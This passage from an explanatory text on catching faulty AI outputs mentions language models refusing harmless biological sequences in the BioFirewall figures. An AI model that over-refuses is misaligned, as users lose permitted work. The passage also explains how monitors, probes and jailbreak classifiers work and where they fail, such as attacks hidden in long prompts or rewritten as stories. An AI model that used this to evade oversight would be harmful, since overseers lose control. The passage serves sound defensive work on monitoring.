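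Human review is the most informative response to an alarm, because it can correct the output and provides a label for later training, but the work it requires is easy to overlook. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a system that looks for malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, and that can refer a case to a person instead of deciding it. If referrals count as detections, the system caught 94.77% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 11.70%. If only outright denials count, it caught 0.80%, with a false alarm rate of 1.51%.

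The system referred 68.5% of the test cases to a person, which neither pair of figures shows. The paper concludes that this rate would rule the system out for most deployments. However, the figures imply that about 70% of the test cases were attacks, so the system would refer closer to 10% of cases in traffic where attacks are rare, which is still about 100,000 reviews per million cases. The paper sensibly recommends that developers report referral rates as well as error rates.

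A system can withhold flagged outputs without a reviewer, but each false alarm then denies the user an acceptable output. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often language models refused when screening biological sequences for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. If one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, only about 1% of Opus 4.8's refusals would involve one. A refusal also doesn't establish that the model recognised the toxin.

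Refusal makes sense when a bad output could do serious harm. For a forum summary, the company could instead show the opening lines of the original post, which are less useful than a good summary but can't include a payment that isn't in the post.

### Asking a stronger judge

A stronger language model costs more to run than a reward model but much less than a person. Xu and colleagues, who sent their reward model's most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, also recorded the running time. These are their results on RewardBench:

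| Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Time | Accuracy, random pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 107 s | 87.3% | 107 s |
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 156 s | 87.2% | 149 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 245 s | 87.5% | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 540 s | 88.2% | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 609 s | 89.1% | 541 s |
| All | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 92.3% | 1,113 s |

Sending the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gained 38% of the possible improvement and took 14% of the extra time. DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge uncertain pairs than random ones, probably because they were harder. Even so, choosing pairs by uncertainty reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while choosing them at random took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

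On ordinary chat questions, the reward model was right 95.8% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, the stronger judge, 95.5%. Sending DeepSeek-R1 the pairs the reward model was uncertain about raised accuracy to 98.3%, higher than either alone, so the two must have made different mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also used this combination to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult open-ended requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone and 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons. Sending DeepSeek-R1 a similar number of randomly chosen comparisons gave 28.5%. These differences may be partly noise, since sending it 6.4% at random gave 26.5%, less than the reward model achieved alone.

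How the company asks the stronger judge also matters. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100 and used the scores to choose among four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. This achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the comparisons were ties. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking GPT-5 which was better instead of scoring each raised the gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of those pairs were very easy, and Landesberg warns that the advantage isn't universal with four responses. Still, the company should probably show the judge a flagged summary next to an alternative instead of asking for a score.

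Developers also need to check how many cases reach the stronger judge. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a safety system that sends a case to its most compute-intensive stage if an earlier classifier's confidence is within a set margin of the threshold. Widening the margin catches more harmful text but uses more compute. For toxic language, the threshold was 0.15, and most samples fell within a margin of 0.15 around it, so they went to the most compute-intensive stage. Average processing time rose from 58.6 to 74.5 milliseconds.

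### Generating another output

Automatically replacing flagged outputs makes false alarms much less harmful, so developers can set a far stricter threshold. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave an early demonstration in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model added one sentence to a short story excerpt, and the sentence was not allowed to introduce an injury to any character. A small classifier checked each sentence, and if it rejected one, the language model wrote another.

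Ziegler and colleagues looked for the strictest threshold that left story quality almost unchanged. They ended up rejecting any sentence with an injury score above about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100,033 new examples, the four versions of the classifier each missed 2 or 3 of the 2,447 injuries and rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

By the arithmetic above, only about 9% of the rejections were correct. This threshold would have been impractical if a person had needed to read every rejected sentence, but here the language model just wrote another one after a false alarm. The classifier rejected 50–60% of the language model's sentences, so the model wrote about two for each one accepted. People preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.2–49.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

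A story can continue in many ways, so rejecting good sentences does little harm. The company could probably also reject flagged summaries of ordinary posts and generate new ones, since each post has many acceptable summaries. This would work less well for a German post, because every German summary might set off the alarm. Repeated attempts also give the policy more chances to produce a bad summary that the alarm misses, so the company should limit the number of attempts. If every attempt is flagged, it should ask a person or show the original post.

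Ziegler and colleagues also tried to make the classifier harder to fool. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier accepted as harmless, GPT-3 paraphrased some of these, and other contractors used a tool that suggested word changes to lower the injury score. The researchers added each set to the training data in turn. This roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find a new failure:

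| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

This improvement couldn't have shown up in the error rates on ordinary examples, because the classifiers missed 2 or 3 injuries both before and after. The time needed to find a failure is a useful measure for a detector that fails too rarely to test by random sampling, but it depends on who is looking. The contractors tended to find borderline cases, while the researchers used the same tool to find more obvious injuries that the classifier had missed.

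### Output classifiers in deployment

Several AI companies now run classifiers on the real traffic of their language models. Most published figures are for classifiers that detect known kinds of harm, which are easier to train for than unfamiliarity in general. These figures still show how few false alarms a deployed system can have and what it costs to run.

Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier checked the user's prompt. Another checked the response as the language model wrote it and could stop it partway through. In automated tests, the language model blocked more than 95% of jailbreaks with the classifiers and 14% without them. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the increase was larger for questions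 about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the language model.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that used much less compute. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the response together with the prompt. This made it harder to disguise a harmful response, but took about 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on about 10% of the traffic. Together with other efficiency improvements, this reduced compute by a factor of 5.4. The smaller classifier accounted for 77% of the remaining compute because it had to read all the traffic.

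In the final version, a linear probe screens all traffic. A probe is a small classifier that reads internal numbers the language model has already computed, so it needs almost no extra compute. A second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier, examines only what the first probe flags. The final system uses less than a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. Scaled down from the 2025 figure, its overhead would be roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the language model, although the systems guarded different models.

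When Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of it. That figure includes any real attacks it caught as well as false alarms. In 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found no single jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

Google DeepMind's probes check prompts instead of responses. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to decide the clear cases and sent the other 8% or so to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model. The combination had a slightly lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the cost saving is more certain than the accuracy gain.

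Monitoring agents seems to take more computing power. *Exstill* (2026), which reviews deployed classifiers, reports that OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users run its Astra model with tools, and that OpenAI described the computing power required as significant.

### An acceptance test

Before relying on its alarms, the company should test them on kinds of shift that it didn't use to build them. If the developers tune a detector on 1,000 German summaries and test it on another 200, they learn only how well it detects German summaries. They should also test it on, say, Polish summaries, summaries of contracts and summaries from a new policy.

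Kramár and colleagues show how much this can matter. They trained their probes only on fairly short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in prompts close to a million tokens long. They also tested them on short attacks that another language model had rewritten as stories. The figures are the share of attacks missed:

| Classifier | Short attacks | Attacks in very long prompts | Rewritten attacks |
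|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% |
| Redesigned attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The two attention probes would have scored about the same in a test on short prompts. Redesigning the probe solved the problem with long prompts but hardly helped with rewritten attacks, so a detector that passes one such test could still fail another.

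For each kind of shift, the company should count how many high-scoring bad outputs it catches. It should test the whole process as well as the detector, because the detector may correctly flag a false German summary that a stronger model then approves. It should also record whether each output was shown, replaced, judged by the stronger model, reviewed or refused.

The company also needs to audit the outputs that set off no alarm. If people check a random sample of 3,000 and find no faults, the company can be 95% confident that the fault rate among these outputs is below about 0.1%, because at a rate of 0.1% a sample that size would contain no faults about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). At two minutes per output, the audit takes 100 hours. One fault in the sample would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

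With the energy detector from the start of this section, an audit of 3,000 passed outputs would include about 23 OOD ones, so the company would soon discover how many it was missing. But even after an audit that found no bad outputs, the true rate could be just under 0.1%, or nearly 950 bad outputs among the roughly 950,000 that passed.

The limit holds only if the auditors can recognise the fault. If they notice half the summaries that misstate tenancy law, finding none in 3,000 puts the rate below about 0.2%. The company can estimate what share of faults the auditors notice by adding summaries with known faults to the audit without telling them which ones. This doesn't work for faults that nobody at the company knows about, so someone with more expertise should check part of the sample.

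The company should repeat these tests after every change to the policy or the reward model. A new policy writes different outputs, so the old audit no longer applies and any conformal threshold needs new examples. A new reward model may have a different zero point, so the company also needs to reset the low-score threshold. The company can reuse earlier tests to check that old problems haven't returned, but it also needs to test a new kind of shift each time. Once the developers have used a shift to improve the detector, testing on that shift no longer shows how the detector handles something unexpected.
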